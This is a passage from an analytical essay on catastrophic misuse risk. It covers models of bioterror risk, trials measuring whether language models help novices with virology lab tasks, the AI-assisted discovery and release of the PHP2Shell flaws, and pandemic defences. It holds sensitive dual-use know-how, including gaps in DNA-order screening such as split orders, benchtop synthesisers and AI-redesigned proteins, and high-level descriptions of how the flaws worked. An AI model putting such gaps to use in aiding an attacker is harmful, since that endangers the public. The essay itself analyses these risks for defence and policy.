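Several of the model's assumptions may exaggerate the danger. In the model, every attack succeeds, and P covers accidents and foolishness as well as malice, so P for misuse alone would be lower. E also stays constant, although an effective defence would reduce it. Sotos answers that new weapons might keep appearing, each needing its own defence, and that a defence is useless until people have made and distributed it. E might also grow, and if it rose by 2 per cent a year from one million, the median lifetime would fall from 69 years to about 43.

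The model also gives every able person the same P. Sotos notes that one able person certain to attack would end civilisation within a year, however peaceful everyone else was. If the apocalyptic residual includes people who would train for years in order to attack, the average biologist's character is a poor basis for estimating the danger.

Uncertainty about P has the opposite effect. If P is equally likely to be two in 100 million or practically zero, the average is still one in 100 million. But with a million able people, the chance of surviving a century rises from 37 to 57 per cent, because civilisation is safe if P is practically zero.

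### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 on a less extreme disaster. According to UnHerd, Rees predicted that a single biological attack or accident ("bioterror or bioerror") would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before the end of 2020. The terms suggest that casualties include people who need hospital treatment as well as those who die.

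Pinker based his argument on the historical record and on the small number of people who want senseless destruction. Besides the anthrax letters, the main successful act of bioterrorism was in 1984, when the Rajneeshee cult poisoned restaurant food in Oregon to keep voters away from a local election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed no one.

Covid-19 then easily passed a million casualties within six months. Rees wins if the pandemic began with a laboratory accident and, barring some other event, loses if the virus passed to people naturally from animals. The bet's period had expired by the time UnHerd wrote about it, some eighteen months into the pandemic, but the bet had not been settled and appears not to have been since. The origin of the virus remains in dispute. In The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, expected Rees to have to pay but thought this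 would be the wrong result.

We would learn little about misuse from either outcome of the bet. Rees would win if a laboratory accident caused the harm, even though nobody intended it. If he lost, we would know only that no such attack happened in about four years. In Sotos's model, the chance of four years without an attack is 96 per cent even with a million people able to carry one out.

### Whether AI gives novices the skill

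Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest published test of whether AI supplies the missing skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports their randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

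The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half. Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

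Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the language-model group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also got further through the tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. On this evidence, a very large benefit from mid-2025 models is unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

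The models looked much more useful for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so novices were not using them to full effect. In the laboratory trial, too, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

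One explanation for the difference is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people gain through hands-on work and can't easily get from a text. Another is that the models often gave wrong advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on the participants' conversations with the models. On the hardest planning problem, only 29 of the 77 people produced a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a safeguard. Both articles come from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological catastrophes. Better advice would probably raise the success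 rate, but we can only guess by how much until somebody repeats the trial.

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that better advice on some steps would matter little because so many steps have to succeed. If seven steps each have a 50 per cent chance, the chance of completing them all is less than 1 per cent. But small improvements also multiply. If AI made every step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as in the trial's estimate for a typical task, each would have a 70 per cent chance, and the chance of completing all seven would rise tenfold to 8 per cent. If it helped with only three steps, the chance would be about 2 per cent. An attacker who notices a failure can also try again. With two attempts at each step and no help from AI, the chance of completing all seven would be 13 per cent.

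Participants in Hong and colleagues' study could make as many attempts as they liked within the eight weeks, but few finished. They had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up. A real attacker would find the work harder without these advantages, but could take longer than eight weeks.

### What developers have found

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule this out is a weaker claim than saying that the models do provide such help, and it is consistent with the laboratory trial.

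In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates, rather than novices, wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those with the model averaged 0.64 and the others 0.37, but the assessors judged no plan fully workable. The test measured only planning, so it doesn't show how the same people would have done in a laboratory. It does suggest that AI may help trained people before it makes novices dangerous. In Sotos's terms, the first people added to E would be those who already have most of the skill, and they are far fewer than novices.

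### Evidence that could settle the question

No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. A repeat with newer models would also need more people than the first trial. If 6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, it would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling to 12 per cent. In an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, one of the trial's senior authors proposes running such studies about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, which is little compared with what AI companies spend, but it took four people more than a year. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

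He also wants trials with teams of experts, but these would be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, there is no agreed measure of success for new research, and the work itself could be dangerous. Money may be less of an obstacle in Britain, where a new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of the lab's two aims is to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

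Trials can measure only ability, not intent. No survey could find the one person in 100 million who would use that ability to kill on a vast scale, and few such people would answer honestly. Failed and abandoned attempts are better evidence of intent. In the chain of factors described at the start, 49 of every 50 attempts fail, so a rising rate would show up in a count of attempts long before it showed up in a count of successes. Police forces, laboratories and companies that sell synthetic DNA each see some of these attempts, but to count them they would have to pool their records and use the same definitions.

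Such a count would miss anyone who worked unnoticed, and more police attention could make attempts appear to rise when only detection had improved. Knowing whether the people behind the attempts were mostly novices or trained biologists would still be useful. Limiting access to AI models and materials would do more good if most were novices, but if most were trained biologists who already had access, laboratories would need to watch their own staff more closely.

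## Whether attackers or defenders gain more in software

The damage from misuse depends on how many people try to do harm and how often they succeed. In software, attackers and defenders both look for flaws in the code, and they increasingly use the same AI tools to find them. It is not obvious which side gains more when the tools improve.

### More effort on both sides

The *offence-defence balance* is how much harm an attacker can do for a given effort, compared with the effort needed to prevent that harm. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes when both sides increase their effort equally. It gives the example of a border wall. A wall that covers half the border is easy to walk around, so building the second half adds far more protection than building the first.

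Their model of hacking starts with a system that has N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random. A flaw that attackers know about and defenders don't is a *zero-day*, and attackers can expect to hold this many:

A × (N − D) ÷ N

If software has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, the expected number that attackers find and defenders miss is 100 × p × (1 − p). When p is 0.001, this number is about 0.1, because attackers find almost nothing. When p is 0.5, attackers find 50 flaws and defenders miss half of those, which leaves 25. When p is 0.999, the number is again about 0.1, because both sides find nearly everything. Improving both sides' tools equally therefore helps attackers until p reaches 0.5 and helps defenders after that.

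Attackers also have to do more work as defenders find more of the flaws. If defenders have found 50 of the 100 flaws, an attacker has to find two, on average, to get one that they missed. If defenders have found 90, the attacker has to find ten, and if they have found 99, a hundred. But even if attackers hold only 0.1 zero-days on average, there is still a chance of about 10 per cent that they hold at least one, which may be all they need.

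Defenders gain the later advantage only if they can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible with missiles. If ten missiles approach a ship and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, two missiles get through on average. With a hundred of each, twenty get through, and the defender can't add interceptors without limit because they would hit one another. But software has a finite number of flaws, so defenders could in principle find them all.

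They can do so only if programmers don't add new flaws as fast as defenders remove old ones, and the model assumes that programmers add none. It also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both sides found exactly the same 50 flaws, attackers would have no zero-days instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might lead both sides to more of the same flaws, which would favour defenders. They also discuss an older argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that repairing flaws achieves little because attackers would seldom have found the same ones. Their model supports his argument when both sides find very few flaws.

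### Users who install the repair late

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is harmless as soon as defenders find it. In practice, somebody has to write a repair and millions of users have to install it. Publishing the repair also helps attackers, who can compare the new version with the old one to see what changed. If they can turn every published repair into an attack, a user who never updates is exposed to every flaw that either side has found, a total of 100 × (1 − (1 − p)²).

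| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that threaten a user who updates at once | Flaws that threaten a user who never updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 100 |

Better tools eventually make users who install every repair immediately almost safe, but leave those who never install repairs exposed to every flaw. Most people are in between. Someone who takes three months to install each repair has an average of 0.5 published flaws unrepaired at any time if there are two repairs a year, and five if there are twenty. As defenders find more flaws, users have to update faster to stay equally safe.

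### The discovery of PHP2Shell

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that web servers use to build pages, tested all this in October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* cites an estimate that PHP runs about 70 per cent of the websites whose server language is known. Researchers called the flaws PHP2Shell, and both let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in.

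PHP's *News Archive* (2026) explains how the two flaws worked. In one, a request could use up the available memory while PHP was still setting up its internal data, and the clean-up routine might then treat the half-finished data as valid. In the other, data from one request could survive after PHP had released the memory that held it, and the next request might use that data before PHP reset it.

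A developer had noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, while dealing with the results of an outside security audit. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), a Japanese account of the PHP Foundation's own review, explains why it wasn't repaired. Nobody had shown how an attacker could use the flaw, so clearer problems came first. The possible repairs would have changed the core of the language and could have broken existing programs or crashed servers. The security team wanted consensus and couldn't agree on which repair to use. The Foundation, which pays for much of PHP's development, later called this a structural failure in its decision-making and resources.

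The security company Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and money from OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August, Calif reported a working attack with the same cause as the problem from 2024, and OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another route of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more in September. The repair became the PHP team's top priority and took ten weeks to finish.

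The companies disagree about how much of this to credit to AI. *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif replied that it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. *PHP2Shell* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Wiz's researchers, who thought that proving the flaws could be exploited was close to the limit of what people could do unaided, and that AI had made it much easier.

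These accounts are largely consistent. A person found the symptom in 2024 without, as far as anyone has reported, any help from AI. The repair became a top priority only after Calif, with help from AI, proved that the problem was dangerous. An attacker with the same models might have produced the same proof and told nobody.

Three teams found the same underlying problem within two weeks, which is some evidence that discoveries are becoming more alike, as Garfinkel and Dafoe expected. The evidence is weak because all three examined the same famous program, and both Calif and Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol. If the pattern is general, it helps whichever side searches first. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, so defenders who start as soon as a new model appears should often have time to write a fix, but are unlikely to have time to get everyone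 to install it.

### The release

The PHP project planned to publish the fix at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. Makers of Linux systems and other distributors received it in advance so that their users could update as soon as it was published. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account of how the plan failed.

At about 15:00 on 20 October, the flaws' identification numbers began to spread online, along with false claims about their severity. In response, PHP brought the release forward by a day. Half an hour after PHP announced the change, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies were already circulating. At 07:41 on 21 October, the security company Chainguard released software that contained the repair, more than six hours before everyone else could get it. The Foundation complained that this let attackers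 study the repair while other users were still waiting for it.

Some of those responsible had reasons for what they did. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that one of the first people to post the numbers was a self-employed consultant who wanted to warn others and had been told by his contact that there was no embargo. Chainguard's chief executive said he had consulted several researchers first and told the group immediately afterwards. But one careless organisation can break an embargo that dozens share, and a well-meaning breach helps attackers as much as a malicious one.

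Before the fix was released, the cyber-security agencies of Britain and the European Union had told organisations to consider disconnecting systems that they could not update immediately. Many did, and ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia among those that took sites offline. The Australian Signals Directorate shut down cyber.gov.au, which carried its advice on the flaws.

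### How many attacks succeeded

Reports of successful attacks seemed to contradict one another for weeks, largely because the sources counted different things. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the release, on one of its *honeypots*, decoy servers set up to attract attackers. According to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaw. Someone at one of the organisations that knew might have leaked it, or the attacker might have found it independently. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, also saw attacks some hours before the repair came out. The Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, nevertheless said that nobody had reported exploitation before the release. Her statement is compatible with what Amazon and Cloudflare saw if the early attacks reached only decoys or failed.

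A security specialist interviewed in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* said that attempts to exploit the flaws rose into the millions after the release. Attempts are a poor guide to harm, because a single program can send the same request to every address on the internet. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) records that Amazon described the flaws as "broadly exploited" on the day of the release. Five days later, SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* still found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell on 23 October but withdrew the claim two days later.

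On 26 October the American cyber-security agency, CISA, added both flaws to its list of those that attackers were exploiting, without naming a victim. Adel Karimi, who works for the AI search company Perplexity, had already recorded 35 cases in which attackers gained control of his decoy servers. He had set up the servers to make the attack easy, so his results show that it could work but not how often it would work elsewhere.

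Real victims then began to appear. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that hackers linked to China took over 25 servers in four countries by combining PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw. In mid-November, a consultant told ITPro that only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, mostly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) mentions dozens of compromised firewalls and a breach of a network affiliated with the American government, by suspects again linked to China. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) also reports attacks on Check Point's security gateways from 30 October, some with destructive tools.

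A handful of incidents could easily involve dozens of machines, and some of these reports may describe the same attacks. Most likely, PHP2Shell caused real but limited damage in its first month and no mass attack succeeded. The known total will probably rise, since victims often discover a break-in weeks or months later. Several of the known victims didn't think of themselves as running a website, but were using PHP because it was built into a security device they had bought.

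### Who updated

The security company Censys scans the internet and records which version of PHP each service reports. About 4.3 million services updated on 22 October and about the same number the next day. The pace then fell to about 350,000 a day by 26 October. On 30 October, 29.6 million services still reported a vulnerable version. In the latest count, from 19 November, more than half of some 50 million exposed servers remained unpatched.

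The average combines two very different groups: services on versions of PHP that were still supported, and services on versions that were not. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* breaks down the Censys data from 26 October by version. Of the services on supported versions, about 11 million had updated and 8.8 million had not, so over half had installed the repair within five days. On PHP 8.5, the newest version, almost three-quarters had. But some 24 million services ran version 8.1 or older, which PHP no longer maintains. Many of their owners would have had to move to a newer version of the language, which can mean rewriting parts of a website.

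The PHP project published fixes for three of the abandoned versions (7.4, 8.0 and 8.1), but only as source code that users had to compile. It published none for versions before 7.4. The most common version on the internet was 7.4.33, reported by about 6.7 million services. Another 1.6 million reported PHP 5.6.40, which dates from 2019.

These counts are rough. Nearly 60 per cent of PHP services hide their version, so Censys can't classify them. Some Linux distributors also repair old versions without changing the version number, so safe services can look vulnerable to anyone checking from outside, including their owners. But the split between the two groups is too large for these errors to explain entirely, and it resembles the last row of the table above. Ten weeks of AI-assisted work gave a good defence to people who kept their software up to date, but left everyone else exposed to attacks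 on published flaws.

### How well the defences held

The ordinary system for repairing software worked for the people it was designed to serve. Rival companies reported what they had found instead of selling it. Secrecy mostly held for ten weeks and broke down about two days before the planned release, although the attempt on 17 October suggests that at least one attacker already knew something. Millions of servers had the repair within two days of its release.

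The most damaging failure came earlier, when PHP's developers had two years to repair the first flaw calmly but could not agree on how. The Foundation has since begun changing its rules so that a majority can decide and leaders step in sooner on hard problems. If it follows through, a failure that did relatively little harm will have improved its defences, which is one of the things antifragility requires.

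Much of the rest was improvised. Cloudflare gave all its customers, including those on free plans, filters that blocked the known forms of attack. The PHP project rescheduled its release and patched versions it no longer supported. One widely used source of ready-made PHP packages depends on volunteers and had no update that day, so its users had to look elsewhere. Switching off websites was the crudest measure. It is very effective against intruders, but it causes some of the same disruption as an attack, and a hospital or a police force can't do it for long.

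These measures only partly explain why there were so few victims. More than half the exposed servers apparently remained unrepaired a month later, yet attackers had broken into very few of them, most likely because the attack was hard to carry out. Entrevue cites researchers at the security company Tenable, who found that attackers have to adapt the attack to each server's precise settings. That protection may not last. The security firm Trail of Bits has kept private a version that its chief executive says works reliably against ordinary settings. If somebody else published a version that worked on only 1 per cent of the 29.6 million services, attackers could use it to break into almost 300,000 of them.

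### Too few people to make repairs

Finding flaws is becoming easy, but someone still has to check each report and write a fix that doesn't break anything. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*. Between July and October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and also dealt with more than a hundred reports that were wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, or at least six for every flaw published.

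AI can take over some of that work. According to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026), the Foundation used Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red to test reports and group those with a common cause, while people made every decision. PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes a scan of other people's PHP packages for flaws. The engineer who ran it wrote small programs that triggered each suspected fault, and the packages' maintainers then judged whether it was a security flaw, an ordinary bug or a false alarm. Nearly all the maintainers welcomed the help.

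OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak programme for defenders who are short of money. Access to a model should help them find flaws and test repairs, but it won't pay the experienced engineers for whom the PHP Foundation sought steady funding after PHP2Shell. That money is hard to raise because companies can build their websites on PHP without contributing.

On 19 November, PHP repaired another 18 flaws, seven of them critical, though they affect only unusual settings. The security firm Depthfirst had found one of these with AI models adapted for security work. A run of discoveries like this could mean that defenders have nearly run out of flaws to find, or that they have barely started. The overlap between separate searches would help show which is true. If one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 30, and 15 are the same, the second team has found three-quarters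 of the first team's flaws. Its 30 flaws are therefore probably about three-quarters of the total, which would be near 40. But teams that use the same AI model will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

### Whether the balance rarely changes

Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that new technologies have seldom shifted the balance between attackers and defenders as much as people feared. Computers have made both hackers and their opponents far more capable, but attacks have not become more common relative to how much people use computers. He expects the same of AI.

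His evidence includes a long record of deaths in armed conflict, which shows no clear trend. O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replies that such deaths don't measure the balance between offense and defense. He has a point, since a country with no hope of defending itself may surrender with hardly any deaths. He also notes that plotting the record on a logarithmic scale makes it look steadier than it was, though he agrees that the lack of a trend is interesting.

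The rate of attacks relative to use is a better measure for software, but it can stay constant while the danger grows. If people use computers for ten times as much and the rate doesn't change, there are ten times as many attacks, and the new targets may include hospitals and power stations. A calm past is also weak evidence about what will happen once AI finds far more flaws, because people may have found only a tiny share so far. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers hold few zero-days when both sides find only a tiny share of the flaws, and many only when both sides find a middling share.

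*a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, a post on LessWrong, compares fears that the balance between attack and defence will be badly upset to predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil production peaked. Oil became expensive, and people responded by finding more of it and using less. Heavy losses from hacking should similarly lead people to spend more on defence. This is a sensible reason to doubt that any advantage for attackers will be permanent. But high prices rewarded oil companies directly for drilling, whereas widely used software can remain short of money. The PHP project supports most of the web and still couldn't afford a second full-time employee. The response may also come late, and a balance that holds on average over decades could still include a few very bad years.

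Tabarrok may well be right about most software over the long run. His argument is less useful for deciding what to do, because if neither side has gained on the other, that is partly because defenders kept working to keep up with attackers.

### Why software favours defenders

Defenders of software have advantages that would be hard to match in other fields. They can copy a repair at almost no cost and send it around the world in seconds, which is how more than eight million PHP services could update in two days. They can test an attack on a copy of the system without endangering anyone. A company like Cloudflare can shield a website whose owner has done nothing to protect it, and an owner with good backups can wipe a compromised server and rebuild it. The owner can also shut the server down for a day without harming it, which is impossible with a person infected by a virus.

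Even here, about 24 million services ran versions of PHP for which its developers issued no ready-made fix. The advantages are smaller still for the software inside firewalls, factory controls and medical equipment, which often stays in use after the manufacturer stops updating it. A fix also cannot undo a data theft or help a patient whose treatment came too late because the hospital's computers were down.

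## Whether engineered pandemics can be contained

People defending against a pathogen lack most of the advantages that defenders of software have. They can't improve a school's ventilation by sending out an update, for example. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt nevertheless argues that nations could make themselves almost immune to engineered pandemics. They would delay attackers' access to dangerous knowledge and materials, detect outbreaks early, and defend people mainly by preventing infection, because he expects medicines to come too late or to fail against some pathogens.

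When he wrote, he knew of no published virus that was likely to start a new pandemic. He feared that well-meaning researchers would soon identify some, that thousands of trained people could then make them, and that one attacker might release several at once.

### Delay

Esvelt would start by keeping the knowledge from spreading. He proposes a treaty against experiments that identify viruses capable of causing pandemics, modelled on the nuclear test bans, and would make research institutions liable for catastrophic misuse of their work. The United States took a step in this direction in July 2026 with a policy that limits federal funding for dangerous *gain-of-function* research, which can make pathogens more harmful or more contagious. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the government concedes in the policy that only new legislation could stop all such work, including privately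 funded research.

The second barrier is physical access to synthetic DNA. Anyone who wants to build a virus from a published genetic sequence needs it, and most laboratories order theirs from specialist companies. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at one of these companies, describes how they screen orders. Software compares each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack wants the government to make screening compulsory, because a company that skips the checks saves money and may win the order.

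Esvelt estimates that secure screening by every supplier would reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. That would provide more than six of the ten halvings needed in the chain of factors described at the start. However, he co-founded a foundation that offers screening, and his estimate covers only attackers who have to buy their DNA, not states and other groups that can make it themselves.

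The screening has several gaps. In 2022 the suppliers who had agreed to a common standard held about 80 per cent of the market, and nobody verified that they kept to it. Customers can bypass the suppliers with *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. An order may also look harmless because the customer has split it among several companies. The databases also need constant revision. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study from October 2025 in which some proteins redesigned by AI got past the screening software in computer tests. The researchers had not shown that the proteins would be dangerous, and the screening companies released fixes before the study appeared.

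Adding a newly discovered danger to a public database would reveal it to attackers. Esvelt proposes keeping the list secret and hiding each real hazard among decoys. Suppliers would encrypt their orders and send them to a central service, which could check them without reading customers' trade secrets. This is one of the few searches for attackers that suit the cryptographic methods described earlier, because it involves looking for a specific sequence.

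*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets two targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened and nine-tenths of those caught a dangerous order, a supplier picked at random would stop it 72 per cent of the time. Someone who approached three suppliers would have a 63 per cent chance of finding one that filled the order, but a 98 per cent chance of alerting at least one. Even quite good screening would therefore protect people mainly by alerting the police, which works only if suppliers report what they find and somebody follows it up quickly.

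### What the law requires

American companies began to screen voluntarily in the mid-2000s, and the government first issued guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. In 2024 the White House required recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but a year later it ordered a replacement policy, which came on 5 November 2026.

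NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

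The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Science, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy doesn't apply to benchtop machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the agency responsible for the standards will get enough money to write them in time.

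The European Union has no such rule in force. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act at the end of 2025 that would impose controls on dangerous sequences, but politicians were still debating it in October 2026, according to a report from Austria, OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). The EESC (2026), an advisory body that represents employers, workers and other groups, wants the law to also require a licence to receive such products, much as governments control the ingredients of illegal drugs.

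Britain published guidance in 2024 that asks suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids to screen orders, and no British law appears to have made screening compulsory since. American rules may have some effect abroad. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening if they need it to sell to American customers. Suppliers with no American customers would not have this incentive.

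### Detect

Doctors might take weeks to notice a new disease, especially one that spreads for a long time before anyone feels ill. Ordinary laboratory tests are sensitive but detect only known pathogens, and an attacker could choose or design one that the tests miss. Esvelt therefore wants *untargeted sequencing*. Technicians would sample wastewater from airports and arriving aircraft, read the genetic fragments in it without choosing any in advance, and search for sequences whose share of the total keeps multiplying. A pathogen can't cause a pandemic without multiplying, so it would eventually show up. If several airports share their results, they can spot a faint rise that no single site would detect.

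How early the pathogen shows up depends on how much sequencing people pay for, because at first almost every fragment comes from bacteria, food and harmless viruses. Suppose, with invented figures, that one fragment in ten million comes from the pathogen when 1 per cent of a city's people are infected. Suppose also that analysts need a hundred such fragments to be confident, reading a billion fragments costs $1,000, and infections triple every five days.

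| Share infected at the alarm | Infections in a city of 10 million | Fragments to read | Cost per sample | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 100,000 | 1 billion | $1,000 | – |
| 0.1 per cent | 10,000 | 10 billion | $10,000 | 10 days |
| 0.01 per cent | 1,000 | 100 billion | $100,000 | 21 days |

Each tenfold increase in spending brings the alarm forward by about ten days. The first increase prevents 90,000 infections before the alarm and the second only 9,000, although preventing those 9,000 may make the difference in whether contact tracers can still cope. Getting laboratory results five days sooner would have the same effect as tripling the sequencing, and may well be cheaper.

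Esvelt thought in 2022 that the United States could monitor all 328 ports of entry for under a billion dollars a year, or at most about $8,400 a day per port. At the invented prices, that would be enough to detect an outbreak once a little over 0.1 per cent of the people sampled were infected. A basic global network at the busiest airports might cost only tens of millions of dollars a year. He expected both costs to fall as sequencing became cheaper.

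Officials also have to be convinced that an alarm warrants action. Cold viruses become more common every winter too, so officials would have to decide within days whether a genetic sequence that was becoming more common was dangerous, perhaps before anybody had visibly fallen ill. If they closed schools over a harmless virus, people might ignore the next alarm. Esvelt's case for the technology is convincing, but he says much less about this decision.

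### Defend

Scientists can design a vaccine within a day of reading a pathogen's genome. Testing, making and distributing it take much longer, and G7 governments have set a target of 100 days. Esvelt points out that 100 days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of Covid-19, it had infected a quarter of people in the United States. If 1,000 new infections tripled every five days without slowing, they would exceed the world's population in about ten weeks. But if other measures held that growth to 10% every five days, there would be only about 6,700 new infections per five days by day 100, and a fast vaccine could still prevent most of the harm.

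Those other measures should work whatever the pathogen is, partly because an attacker might release several at once, and each might need its own vaccine. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, by Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, recommends protective equipment that people can trust, and buildings with good ventilation and germ-killing lights.

Equipment matters most for the people who keep everyone else alive. According to Esvelt, 4.6 per cent of Americans supply food, water, energy and policing. Including healthcare and critical manufacturing raises the share to about 10 per cent, or roughly 35 million people. A simple reusable respirator costs around $40, so equipping them all would cost about $1.4 billion. Powered respirators, which blow filtered air into the mask and so depend less on a tight fit, cost $1,000 or more each, or at least $35 billion in total. Esvelt wants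 a better device than either, which nobody had built when he wrote. It would be comfortable enough to wear all day, safe to take off, and trusted enough that people would go to work during a plague that kills most of those it infects.

Respirators filter very well in laboratories, but trials in real life have been less encouraging. In a trial of nearly 2,900 American health workers, published in 2019, those given disposable respirators caught flu about as often as those given surgical masks. The workers were supposed to wear them only near patients, so many could have caught flu elsewhere. Even a nearly perfect filter may not be enough beside a very contagious person. Esvelt estimates that somebody sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units, of which a good powered respirator would let through between one and six. He warns that such estimates are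 very imprecise, but they are a reason to clean the air as well.

Ventilation replaces the air in a room and filtration removes particles from it, and neither requires the occupants to do anything. A study of more than 10,000 classrooms in the Italian region of Marche found at least 74 per cent less Covid-19 transmission in those with mechanical ventilation. However, only about 300 classrooms had it, and because they were not chosen at random, their schools may have differed in other ways.

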